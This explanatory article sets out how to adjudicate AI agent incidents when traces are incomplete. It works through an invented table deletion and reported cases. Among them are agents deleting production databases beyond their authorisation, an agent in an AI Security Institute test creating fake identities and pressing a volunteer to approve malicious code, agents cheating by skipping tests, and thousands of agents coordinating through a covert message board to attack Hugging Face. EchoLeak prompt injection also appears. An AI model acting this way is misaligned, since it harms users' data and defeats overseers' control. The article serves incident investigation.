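# Classifying ambiguous AI failure incidents when logs or traces are incomplete

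## What it means to rule on a suspected AI failure

Classifying an AI failure incident means deciding from the surviving evidence whether an AI system failed, what caused the event and how much harm followed. Companies that run AI systems, outside investigators, regulators and people who maintain public incident databases all make these decisions. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a command line, a browser or a database connection. Agents have made classification harder because they may take thousands of steps between the request and the result, and the evidence about those steps is often partial. A suspected incident, or case, is an event that someone has put forward as a possible failure but no one has ruled on yet.

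In an invented case, a company that sells bookkeeping software asks a coding agent to merge duplicate customer entries in a database and then run the tests. The agent starts at 14:00. At 14:50 its container, the isolated software environment it runs in, restarts and loses everything it had recorded since its last save at 14:10. The agent resumes, and at 14:55 it reports that the job is done and all tests pass. The next morning a customer finds that its table of invoices is gone. The database server's own command log shows that the table was deleted at 14:31 by a command from an account that the agent shares with two engineers and a scheduled clean-up script.

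### Four questions inside one

Deciding whether the agent failed means answering at least four questions. The first is whether the event happened at all. Somebody may have renamed the table, or restored it an hour later under another name, and the agent's report of success doesn't help because it comes from the system under suspicion. The second is whether the AI system was involved, which is unclear because the account is shared. The third is whether the agent caused the harm in any useful sense. Even if it was involved, it may not have if it only ran a script in which an engineer had left a delete command. The fourth is how bad the harm was, which depends on whether last night's backup works and how many invoices arrived after it.

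Disputes about real incidents often concern only some of these. In December 2025, a system at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, went down for 13 hours after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to a Financial Times account relayed by The Standard. In a reply printed in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, "not AI", and described the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of 39 regions. The dispute is therefore about cause and size. Both accounts of the cause could be true, since people may have given the agent too much access and the agent may then have used it destructively.

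Severity can also change after the fact. According to the founder's account in 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that serves car-rental firms, in about nine seconds in April 2026. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, listed significant data loss among the harms. The hosting provider at first indicated that it could not recover the data, but Tom's Hardware later reported that the provider had restored it, apparently in full. The disruption had still lasted 30 hours, but anyone who had rated the case as a permanent loss would have had to revise the rating.

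None of the four questions can be answered until somebody writes a case definition, which states what counts as a failure, and reasonable people disagree about what belongs in it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) uses the example of an office agent that emails confidential information to the wrong person, and separates what happened from whether it broke a policy and who was responsible. A real dispute followed a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, an agent powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities during a cybersecurity exercise and pressed a volunteer on a real software project to approve malicious code. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute commented that if you ask an AI system to hack, it hacks, and that talk of "going rogue" hides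 the human decisions behind the event. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, stressed that agents kept choosing routes their operators had not authorised. The two hardly disagree about the facts, but whether the case is a failure depends on the definition. If a failure means "the agent acted outside its authorised scope", the case is one whatever the humans got wrong, but if it means "the agent departed from the goal it was given", the case may not be.

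### Logs, traces and written reasoning

A log is a machine-written list of events and their times, such as the database server's list of commands. A trace, or transcript, is the step-by-step record of a single agent's run. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides what a trace should hold into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are the task, the developer's standing instructions and the list of available tools. During execution, the model writes text, which usually triggers a tool call, and the result or error message feeds into the next step. This loop repeats until the agent finishes or hits a limit. The outputs are the final answer and, in a test, the grade and the grader's reasons for it.

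The record is everything that documents a case, including logs, traces, system settings, messages, interviews and press reports. In the case of the missing invoices, the trace has a 40-minute gap, but the gap in the record as a whole is smaller because the server recorded activity at its end of the connection during the same period.

Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act, and the trace may preserve this "chain of thought", which can be very informative. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning plainly showed its plan to cheat by skipping software tests. The paper also cites research showing that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, and that training which penalises a model for incriminating reasoning can lead it to hide the behaviour. If the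 lost trace turned up and contained the line "drop the old invoices table", that would be strong evidence that the command came from the agent, but weaker evidence of why the agent issued it. If the trace had no such line, the command could still have come from the agent.

An agent's later explanations deserve even more suspicion. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes and, according to Fortune (2025), admitted to unauthorised actions when its user questioned it. Such an admission is new text generated in response to a leading question. It can help investigators decide where to look, but they still need the command logs.

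### Why records have holes

Most gaps have ordinary explanations, and the most common may be that nobody set the system up to record the missing information. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and found that logging tools commonly keep inputs, outputs and timings, while fewer keep the agent's reasoning or the permissions behind an action. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that shows a database call but omits both the query and the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct the call. Developers mostly keep traces for debugging, as *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out, so a tool history may show that an agent sent a message without showing which user request authorised the recipient. Similarly, the server log in the invented case records the deletion but not whether anyone approved it.

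Other material existed but was later lost. *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on tracing cyberattacks, lists several routine losses, including security monitoring systems wrongly filtering out or merging bulky records of file activity. Restarts also cut traces short, and container resets contributed to small gaps in most of the transcripts behind METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside evaluator's study of the attack by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. Instructions planted in an agent's input may exist only while the agent runs and leave no copy, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for agents.

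Logs may also be missing because the provider has deleted them on schedule. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. A customer who notices missing invoices in week six may therefore be too late to recover the logs. *Beyond Predictable Paths* refers to a retention period of at least six months, which would cover most complaints of this sort.

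Sometimes the evidence exists but its owner withholds it, for reasons such as customers' privacy, trade secrets or embarrassment. Amazon had an internal report on the December outage but never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*; the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people. Even a complete and available record can be false. Nian and colleagues found that only two of the approaches they surveyed protected records in a way that would expose later changes. Without that protection, a person or program with the right access can alter an entry without leaving any sign.

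### Adjudication, and how to tell whether it works

Someone still has to rule on the missing table. In adjudication, reviewers apply a written definition to a fixed file of evidence and rule on whether the case meets it. For example, three engineers from outside the team read the same case file and decide whether it meets the definition "the agent issued a destructive command that nobody had authorised". The practice is much older than AI agents. In clinical trials, committees of physicians decide whether a patient's reported heart attack meets the trial's definition of one. Drug-safety assessors judge how likely it is that a medicine caused a reaction, often from reports that lack the dose, the dates or the patient's history. Aviation investigators classify the causes of accidents at several levels, from the pilot's error up to the organisation's habits. Ezell and colleagues take the investigators'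 scheme as one model for AI agents.

Measuring reviewers' mistakes requires a reference set, a collection of cases with carefully established verdicts. For example, the set might contain 200 old runs with full traces, in which a slow and thorough investigation has found 50 real failures. Sensitivity is the share of true failures that the reviewers flag, so if they catch 45 of the 50, it is 90 per cent. Specificity is the share of non-failures that they correctly pass, so if they clear 147 of the other 150, it is 98 per cent. The same test works for a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, and Kirgis and colleagues advise running it on cases that were not used to write the instructions. A reference set made of runs with full traces will probably overstate the accuracy of reviewers who usually work with incomplete ones.

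### One case and many

Deciding what to conclude about the missing invoices is a different problem from estimating how often such agents delete customers' data, and a method that works for one can do badly at the other. Suppose those reviewers, who catch 90 per cent of real failures and correctly clear 98 per cent of sound runs, check 10,000 runs of which 100 are real failures. They catch 90 of the failures and wrongly flag 198 of the 9,900 sound runs. Fewer than a third of the 288 flagged runs are real failures, and anyone who uses the share of runs flagged as the failure rate will report 2.9 per cent when the truth is 1 per cent. Someone who reopened each flagged run could clear most of the sound ones, but the published rate would stay wrong unless someone also corrected the count, including the 10 failures that nobody flagged.

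A wrong ruling does harm whether it blames the agent or clears it. If reviewers blame the agent for a deletion that the clean-up script made, the company restricts the wrong thing and the script runs again next week. If they clear an agent that did delete the table, it keeps its access and goes on to work with another customer's data. Aggregate figures can also be wrong in both directions. Kirgis and colleagues examined a benchmark that simulates an airline's customer service and found that 25 of its 50 tasks contained errors or ambiguities. Removing those tasks raised the share on which an agent succeeded in all five attempts, averaged over 13 models, from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent, so much of the apparent agent failure was bad marking. The scores also hid real failures, since two models with similar results on the benchmark differed about fourfold in how often a persistent customer could talk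 them into breaking the airline's policy.

Whether a missed failure or a false alarm matters more depends on what the ruling is for. Kirgis and colleagues would minimize misses and tolerate false alarms when looking for coding agents that delete databases, because such events are rare and a person can check each flagged run. A study of whether some behaviour makes agents less likely to succeed needs to control both errors, since either can bias the result.

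A failure rate is also hard to interpret without its denominator and the test conditions. AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs across seven models. That is about 8 per cent of runs, but nine of the ten came from Mythos 5 and one from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the pooled figure describes neither model. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and deliberately allowed internet access, and some of its prompts were misconfigured. An OpenAI spokesperson told Scientific American that the conditions did not reflect ordinary use. That is a fair objection to applying the 8 per cent figure to ordinary customers, but it does not affect whether the Mythos 5 agent deceived a real person.

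### From suspicion to published verdict

AISI's case began with an alert about unusual network traffic. The institute declared a security incident and later published its counts. Few organisations can give every alert that much attention. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that AI companies log all such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work.

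In the invented case, the customer's complaint raises the suspicion. The company's first job is to copy whatever still exists (the server log, both surviving pieces of the trace, the account's permissions and the exact version of the agent) before any of it expires or someone deletes or changes it. An investigator then assembles the case file and marks the gap from 14:10 to 14:50 on its timeline, so that reviewers do not assume the agent did nothing during that time. The case definition should already exist by then, because people who write it after reading the file can shape it to fit the verdict they expect.

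The reviewers rule separately on the event, the agent's involvement and the cause. The file may lack something the definition requires, such as any sign of whether an engineer approved the deletion. Nian and colleagues treat a rule that nobody can check against the record as undecidable, not as followed, and the reviewers need a verdict of "undetermined" for the same reason. The reviewers rate severity once the company knows what its backups hold. The published verdict should state the definition, the evidence and the missing 40 minutes, so that if an engineer later finds a copy of the lost trace, the reviewers can reopen the case and see which of their answers it changes.

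## The possible verdicts, and the evidence each requires

Reviewers ruling on the missing invoices need a case definition that still works when 40 minutes of the trace are gone. Such a definition lists the criteria that must all hold, the evidence that can support each one, and the events that resemble failures but are excluded. It also needs a rule for what to conclude about each criterion when the evidence is absent, because otherwise each reviewer will fill the gap in their own way.

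Public databases offer models for the criteria. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives five questions to the editors of that database, an open archive of reported harms from AI. Was there a specific event? Can anyone identify an AI system? Did that system help to cause the event? Did harm or credible near harm follow? Is the evidence adequate? The last question covers the case as a whole, but reviewers of a single deletion also need to know which criterion lacks support. For the definition "the agent issued a destructive command that nobody had authorised", the rules might look like this.

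| Part of the definition | Supporting evidence | If that evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A command destroyed live customer data | Server command log; a search for the table under other names | Undetermined, unless a comparison with a backup shows the loss |
| The agent issued the command | Trace; connection records that tell the agent from the account's other users | Undetermined; the agent's own later account cannot fill the gap |
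| Nobody had authorised it | The original request; approval records; interviews with both engineers | Silence counts as "not authorised" only if the system would have recorded an approval |
| Exclusion: the table was in a test copy | Database name and settings | Treat the data as live |

The more consistently a company logs approvals, the more strongly a missing entry suggests that an action was unauthorised. Suppose the company's system logs 95 per cent of approvals. An approved deletion would then leave no entry only 5 per cent of the time, while an unapproved one would never leave an entry. A missing entry therefore multiplies by 20 the odds that nobody approved the deletion. If engineers instead give half of their approvals aloud, without logging them, a missing entry only doubles those odds.

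The AI Incident Database accepts or rejects reports under a growing set of rules, on the grounds that AI lacks aviation's clear definitions. A growing rule set suits an archive that keeps receiving reports of new kinds of events. A company that wants to compare this year's failures with last year's should keep its definition fixed, or re-rate old cases whenever it changes the wording.

### Incident, issue and hazard

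As of July 2025, there was no consensus on what counts as an AI "incident", according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm event that implicates an AI system. It classifies alleged harms that have not yet occurred or have not been detected separately, as "issues". McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed that class in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* after reports that showed a danger but no event had accumulated in the review queue.

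The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines incidents differently. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) call an event an incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and a hazard if it could plausibly do so. They count near misses as hazards.

| What happened | AI Incident Database | OECD |
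|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the table and the customer loses data | Incident | Incident |
| An engineer happens to be watching and cuts the connection in time | Incident (near harm) | Hazard |
| The database refuses the command because the account lacks permission | Usually not an incident | Hazard, if harm was plausible |
| A researcher shows on a test copy that a planted instruction makes the agent delete tables | Issue | Hazard |

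When the engineer cuts the connection, the two organisations classify the case differently, although the facts are not in dispute. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* would classify it as the database does, since its working definition of an incident includes near misses. The refused command is treated differently because Atherton and McGregor count a near harm only when something outside the system prevented the damage, so an event stopped by a built-in safeguard working as designed usually doesn't qualify. The OECD has no such condition. A combined count of "incidents" from both sources therefore mixes events that meet different definitions.

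The tests of cause also differ. Atherton and McGregor want editors to consider whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. If the agent only launched a clean-up script that was going to run a minute later anyway, this test excludes the case. The case could still count under the OECD's wording, "directly or indirectly". The word "alleged" also means that an entry needs little evidence, because the database records what sources claim without establishing whether the claims are true. The customer's public complaint might be enough for an entry, but a company deciding whether to restrict its agent needs more evidence.

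The verdict can depend on what counts as harm. By 2022 the database had received at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints, but it held them back until someone could document that the system had misidentified a Palestinian. McGregor and colleagues noted that the system's existence could itself be treated as an injury to privacy and non-discrimination. If reviewers accept that reading, the case is also an incident under the OECD's definition, which lists human rights violations among its harms. Otherwise, it is probably a hazard.

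### Realised harm and demonstrated capability

Coders can avoid some of these disagreements by recording the facts in separate fields before choosing a label. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 public disclosures about AI agents from 2022 to 2026, does this. It marks harm as realised only when a real party suffered a consequence. The Replit deletion counts as realised. EchoLeak counts as demonstrated, because researchers showed in June 2025 that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data, but nobody documented harm to a customer.

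A separate field records how the event became public. Harm was realised in 179 of 202 records of attacks seen in the wild and failures that involved no attacker, but in only 5 of 285 records of researchers' vulnerability reports and demonstrations. The fields need to be separate because a research demonstration can still cause harm. In one of those five records, a demonstration's code ran on the machines of 16 users who had not consented, so the coders marked the harm as realised.

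A third field records the causal role: the agent acted, the AI was the target, a person acted on the AI's output, or someone merely elicited a response. Coders flagged 113 records as "agency debatable" because the choice was doubtful. To check how much this doubt matters, Kumar and colleagues calculated the share of agent-acted records that involve realised harm in several ways. The share was 33 per cent (124 of 380) using their original judgements and 32 per cent (100 of 315) without the flagged records. When they moved flagged records into or out of the group to make the share as low or as high as possible, it ranged from 27 to 42 per cent. None of these figures is a failure rate, because the registry doesn't count agents that ran without trouble.

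The registry's coders also enter "unknown" when a source does not mention a guardrail. Sources left out whether a control had worked in 390 of the 487 records, so treating silence as "no working control" would have added an unsupported finding to about 80% of them. The labels need more checking, however. One curator settled them, and a second person reviewed every record with those labels in view, so nobody knows how often two coders working separately would agree. Kumar and colleagues also disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents.

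### Graded verdicts from drug safety

Deciding whether a medicine caused a rash is much like deciding whether an agent deleted a table. In both cases, one event happened soon after another, there are other possible causes, and the records are incomplete. Drug-safety assessors seldom answer with a plain yes or no. Many use the six categories in *The use of the WHO-UMC system for standardised case causality assessment*, published by the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which supports the World Health Organization's drug-monitoring programme. The last column below adapts these categories to the invoices case.

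| Category | What the assessor needs | Counterpart for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing; no other explanation; a plausible response when the drug stops; a specific, recognised reaction; its return on re-exposure, if necessary | Trace and server log show the same command, and nobody else was connected |
| Probable | Reasonable timing; other causes unlikely; a reasonable response when the drug stops | Connection records point to the agent |
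| Possible | Reasonable timing, but another cause could also explain the event | The agent was active, but so was the script |
| Unlikely | Timing makes a link improbable, and other causes are plausible | The agent's last known connection closed before 14:31 |
| Conditional | The assessor needs more data, or is already examining them | Someone is looking for a copy of the lost trace |
| Unassessable | Information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it or verify it | The logs have expired and no copy exists |

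Engineers can rerun an agent on a copy of the database, whereas doctors can rarely justify giving a patient the suspect drug again. But a model may act differently from one run to the next, so a harmless rerun would not rule out the agent as the cause.

The Naranjo scale replaces most of this judgement with addition. An assessor answers ten questions with "yes", "no" or "do not know". According to *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions*, the score rises by 2 points if the reaction followed the drug and falls by 1 if it did not, and the same points apply to whether the reaction returned on re-exposure. The absence of other causes adds 2 points, and their presence subtracts 1. The other questions, such as those on earlier reports, improvement after the drug stopped, blood levels and dose, add at most 1 point each. Totals run from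 −4 to 13. *Causality and preventability assessment of adverse drug reactions and adverse drug events* classes a total of 9 or more as definite, 5 to 8 as probable, 1 to 4 as possible, and 0 or less as doubtful.

An answer of "do not know" scores 0, which causes problems when records are poor. A file with nothing on re-exposure, placebo, blood levels or dose loses 5 of the 13 possible points, so it can score at most 8, which is too low for a verdict of "definite". A file with no information at all scores 0 and is rated "doubtful", the same verdict given when the evidence suggests the drug was not the cause.

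Adding up points can also hide a failed criterion. In *Safety evaluation of a buffer used in the lyophilization of canine platelets*, researchers scored five beagles on the scale. For the fifth dog, they answered "no" to whether the event had followed the drug, but the total of 4 still made a drug reaction "possible". The points came from earlier reports of the reaction, the lack of other causes and the lack of a reaction to placebo. The researchers scored the "no" as 0, but the usual −1 would have left a total of 3, which is still "possible". A definition that required the event to follow the drug would have ruled out a drug reaction.

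In practice, too, a low score on the Naranjo scale is only weak evidence that the suspected cause was not responsible. *Vaccine-Related Autoimmune Hepatitis* cites figures comparing the scale with a specialised method for assessing liver injury. The Naranjo scale had a sensitivity of 54 per cent and a negative predictive value of 29 per cent, which means that fewer than a third of its negative results were also negative by the specialised method.

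Assessors also apply these systems inconsistently. In *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017), four experienced raters judged 48 drug-event pairs, with two raters using each method on each pair. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.61 for the WHO-UMC categories and 0.27 for a flowchart from Liverpool. The flowchart's developers had reached 0.43 with published case reports (*Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*). In *Imputation of adverse drug reactions* (Varallo, Planeta and colleagues, 2017), a pharmacist and three final-year students rated 44 cases, and kappa was 0.36 for WHO-UMC and 0.20 for Naranjo.

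So explicit steps did not produce more agreement than guided judgement in either comparison, though the samples were small and the raters' experience varied widely. Missing evidence was one reason. Mouton and colleagues report that raters did not know how to proceed through the flowchart when nobody had stopped the drug or when laboratory results were unavailable. All these figures measure consistency, and raters can agree on a wrong answer. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre itself cautions that no such system has produced a precise and reliable estimate of how likely a causal link is.

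### Why "undetermined" is not "no failure"

A verdict of "no failure" should require positive evidence, because the company then closes the file and an analyst later counts the run as a success. Such evidence could be a recovered trace that shows the agent running tests at 14:31, or a connection record that ties the command to the script. Treating a lost trace as evidence that nothing failed is a mistake. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mistake in incident counts, where analysts treat missing data as an absence of harm. For trends, it recommends abstaining when experts cannot narrow an estimate to within a factor of 100, and reporting the abstention as a finding.

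For single cases, it helps to say which kind of "undetermined" applies. The WHO-UMC categories separate files that can still be completed from files that can't. Tozzi et al. (2013), who built a tool for judging whether a vaccine caused an adverse event, also separate "indeterminate" from "unclassifiable". For agents, one might use "indeterminate" for a complete file with conflicting evidence, and "unclassifiable" for a file with too little information to judge. More expert opinion might settle an indeterminate case, but an unclassifiable case calls for better logging, which will only help with future incidents.

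### How much proof a ruling needs

Suppose that reviewers must choose between "failure" and "no failure", and let *p* be the probability of a failure given everything in the file. C_FP is the cost of a false positive, a wrong ruling of "failure", and C_FN the cost of a false negative, a wrong ruling of "no failure". Both are extra costs compared with ruling correctly. A ruling of "failure" is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. The expected cost of "no failure" is *p* × C_FN. "Failure" is the cheaper ruling when

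(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN.

Adding *p* × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < *p* × (C_FP + C_FN), so reviewers should rule "failure" when

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Suppose the company is deciding whether to remove the agent's permission to delete tables. Removing it needlessly would cost $20,000 in slower work, and wrongly leaving it in place would cost $180,000 in expected damage to other customers. The threshold is 20/(20 + 180), or 0.10, so a 10% chance that the agent was at fault is enough to justify removing the permission. A published finding has different costs. If wrongly blaming the agent costs $90,000, partly because the real culprit keeps deleting tables, and wrongly clearing it costs $60,000, the threshold is 90/(90 + 60), or 0.60. Evidence that puts the probability of fault between 0.10 and 0.60 would therefore justify restricting the agent but not publicly stating that it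 failed.

False blame mostly harms the agent's maker and a miss mostly harms customers, so whoever assigns weights to these harms largely decides the threshold, and should do so before reading the file. The probability *p* is also hard to estimate, but a range is often enough. Reviewers who can say only that *p* lies between 0.2 and 0.5 still know that it exceeds a threshold of 0.10.

The verdict "undetermined" also has a cost, C_U, which covers further searching and precautions in the meantime. It is the cheapest verdict when C_U is less than both expected costs of error, which happens when *p* lies between C_U/C_FN and 1 − C_U/C_FP. If leaving the published finding open costs $18,000, that range is 18/60 to 1 − 18/90, or 0.30 to 0.80. A higher C_U narrows the range, and above $36,000 the range disappears.

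### A refuge for hard cases

Reviewers can abuse the third verdict, "undetermined", to avoid conflict and finish sooner. A ruling of "failure" angers the people who built the agent, and "no failure" may later prove embarrassing. The undetermined class can be large. In an older coding of 100 cases at the AI Incident Database, 44 were "unclear/unknown" on whether harm had occurred or nearly occurred, compared with 41 in which harm had occurred. That may reflect thin press reports as much as coders' reluctance to decide, and the count alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

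Mouton and colleagues offer some evidence that raters can use an "unassessable" verdict responsibly. With the WHO-UMC categories, 13 of 96 ratings were "unassessable". Both raters chose it in five cases and only one did in three, so agreement on that verdict was 0.77, higher than for "probable" or "possible". The Liverpool flowchart has no such outcome, so the researchers recorded "unassessable" when raters got stuck or could not choose, and agreement on it was only 0.29. The numbers are very small, but they support giving the verdict its own criteria rather than using it for whatever cases are left over.

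Organisations can add three checks on undetermined verdicts. A cap on their share discourages laziness, but a hard limit of 15 per cent would force reviewers to make up verdicts if a third of the files really lacked the decisive log. The cap works better as a trigger for an audit. Reviewers should also have to name the missing item and the verdict it would change, because "insufficient evidence" on its own could describe any case. Finally, they should give a probability even when they decline to rule. The organisation can then spot a reviewer who writes 0.5 on every file, and can check old estimates against any lost trace that later turns up. A single number can give a hunch false precision, a concern supported by the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's warning. A range such as 0.4 to 0.7 avoids much of that problem and still shows whether the case is near a threshold.

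A company can still get an "undetermined" verdict by keeping poor logs, but reviewers can at least record who was responsible for the gaps in the logs.

### A verdict on the missing invoices

Suppose the case file now contains a little more evidence. A search has found no copy of the table under another name. The surviving trace shows that the agent deleted one of its own temporary tables before 14:10, so it was using deletion commands. The clean-up script starts at 14:30 each day, but its code should touch only temporary tables. Both engineers recall not being connected, and the company's hosting provider is looking for a disk copy that might contain the lost trace.

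The server log, the customer's complaint and the failed search together establish that the event happened, and none of them depends on the agent's own report.

The reviewers settle on a probability of 0.70 that the agent issued the command, 0.20 that the script did, and 0.10 that an engineer did. The WHO-UMC category is "possible", because the script started a minute earlier and is a serious alternative cause. The Agent Incident Registry's coders would probably mark the harm as realised and the agency as debatable.

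The loss counts as the agent's own failure only if the agent issued the command and nobody had authorised it. The request to merge duplicate customers hardly covers deleting invoices, but engineers at this company sometimes approve steps aloud. The reviewers estimate a 0.80 probability that nobody approved the command, if the agent issued it. The probability that the case meets the definition is then 0.70 × 0.80, or 0.56. At the costs above, publishing "failure" has an expected cost of $39,600, "no failure" $33,600 and "undetermined" $18,000, so the verdict is "undetermined, pending the disk copy". With only "failure" and "no failure" to choose from, the reviewers would have cleared the agent even though it had probably failed. Because 0.56 is far above 0.10, the company also removes the agent's right to delete tables while it waits for the copy.

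The customer certainly lost the use of its invoices overnight. The full severity of the harm is undetermined because we won't know whether any invoices are permanently lost until someone restores last night's backup and counts those that arrived after it was made.

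## Establishing what the record contains and what is missing

Investigators can't yet reach a verdict on the missing invoices because of a known gap, the 40 minutes lost in the restart. In larger incidents, investigators often don't know where the gaps are or how much activity is missing. They can find out by comparing their evidence with a list of what a full record would contain, and by checking records against each other.

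### What a full record would hold

Ezell and colleagues group the causes of agent incidents into three types. System factors include training data, the developer's standing instructions and the scaffolding, which is the software that passes inputs and outputs between the model and its tools. Contextual factors come from the agent's surroundings, such as an unclear request, a web page with planted instructions or a tool with too much access. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. To tell these causes apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools. The table below lists the main items and the question about the deleted table that each would leave unanswered if it were missing.

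| Group | Item | Question left open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Standing instructions and the user's request | Did anyone tell the agent to delete tables, or forbid it? |
| Activity logs | Files, messages and web pages the agent read | Did planted or mistaken text lead to the deletion? |
| Activity logs | Scaffolding logs | Did the model write the delete command, or did the software around it garble another one? |
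| Activity logs | Written reasoning | Did the agent mistake the invoices for duplicates? |
| Activity logs | Responses and tool calls | Did the agent send the command at all? |
| Activity logs | Times and identifiers | Which run sent it, and had the clean-up script already started? |
| System documentation | Model version, settings and change log | Did a recent update introduce the fault, and can anyone rerun the same agent? |
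| Tool information | Permissions and usage instructions | Why could the agent delete a live table? |
| Tool information | The tool's state before and after, and any errors | What did the table hold, and did the command succeed? |

Written reasoning, tool calls and times are the most valuable items in this scheme because they can point to causes in all three families, while information about tools mainly reveals contextual causes. The server's log partly makes up for the lost tool calls, but no other machine is likely to have a copy of the agent's reasoning.

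When records are incomplete, investigators may know what happened but not why. Public advisories on EchoLeak, an email attack on Microsoft's office assistant, described the leak but left out the logs and the model's reasoning. Ezell and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the assistant had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests, or had recognized them as malicious and complied anyway. The two faults may well need different fixes. Even full access doesn't guarantee that investigators will find the cause. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. The company suspected that several changes had combined to cause the problem, although each had looked beneficial alone.

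### Testing one record against another

After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how much of the record they had. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, intending to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR, about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared store of software packages, and about 700 later joined the attack.

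The investigators had a copy of this improvised message board and a set of the agents' transcripts. The copy held about 1.2 million relevant entries, but 87 per cent of them were fragments of roughly 5,900 files, because the agents split each file across many entries. A random sample of entries would have been mostly fragments, so METR instead sampled 100 messages that were not files and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. If no transcript contains the action that wrote a message, the set of transcripts is incomplete.

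The direction of this test matters because someone who started from the transcripts and collected their messages could not discover that a transcript was missing. METR acknowledges that a larger message database, which it built from transcripts for other purposes, has this limitation.

When the investigators first ran the test, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Fifteen of the sampled messages concerned the attack, and the investigators identified which agents wrote three of them. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and identified six. It then sampled 2,000 messages, kept about 300 that very clearly concerned the attack, and traced 25 per cent of those. The transcripts therefore left out most of the agents' messages about the attack, even though they had been chosen for their links to it.

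OpenAI then supplied a much larger set of transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, the search found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more.

METR gives no confidence intervals for these counts, but Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, can supply them. If a search traces *k* of *n* messages, and *q* = *k*/*n*, the 95 per cent interval is

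(*q* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

| Transcripts | What the search found | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 285 | Authors of 3 of 15 attack messages | 20% | 7 to 45% |
| About 285 | Authors of 6 of the same 15, in OpenAI's closer search | 40% | 20 to 64% |
| About 285 | Authors of 25% of about 300 attack messages, in OpenAI's replication | 25% | 20 to 30% |
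| About 1,300 | Exact action for 93 of 100 messages | 93% | 86 to 97% |
| About 1,300 | Exact action or likely author for 99 of 100 | 99% | 94.6 to 99.8% |

The first result, three out of 15, showed that the first set probably lacked most of the attack, but not how much was missing. The later result, 99 out of 100, is far better, though the samples differ because the early rows cover only messages about the attack. METR concludes that agents in the final set produced "well over 95%" of the relevant board activity. That claim is slightly stronger than 99 out of 100 can support alone, because the interval for that result starts just below 95%. OpenAI chose the final transcripts by searching the test's runs from those days for the board's address, which also supports the conclusion. The published categories add up to 101, so one count must be off by one, but a difference of one message would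 change little.

These intervals allow only for luck in drawing the sample. The jump from three to six on the same 15 messages shows a different error, a search that overlooks authors who are present. If the search finds a share *s* of the authors who are there, then

share traced = coverage × *s*.

OpenAI's replication traced 25 per cent and put coverage at roughly 30 per cent, which implies that *s* was about 0.83. Investigators can measure *s* directly by running the search on messages whose authors they already know. They also need to check some of the matches, because false matches make a record look more complete than it is.

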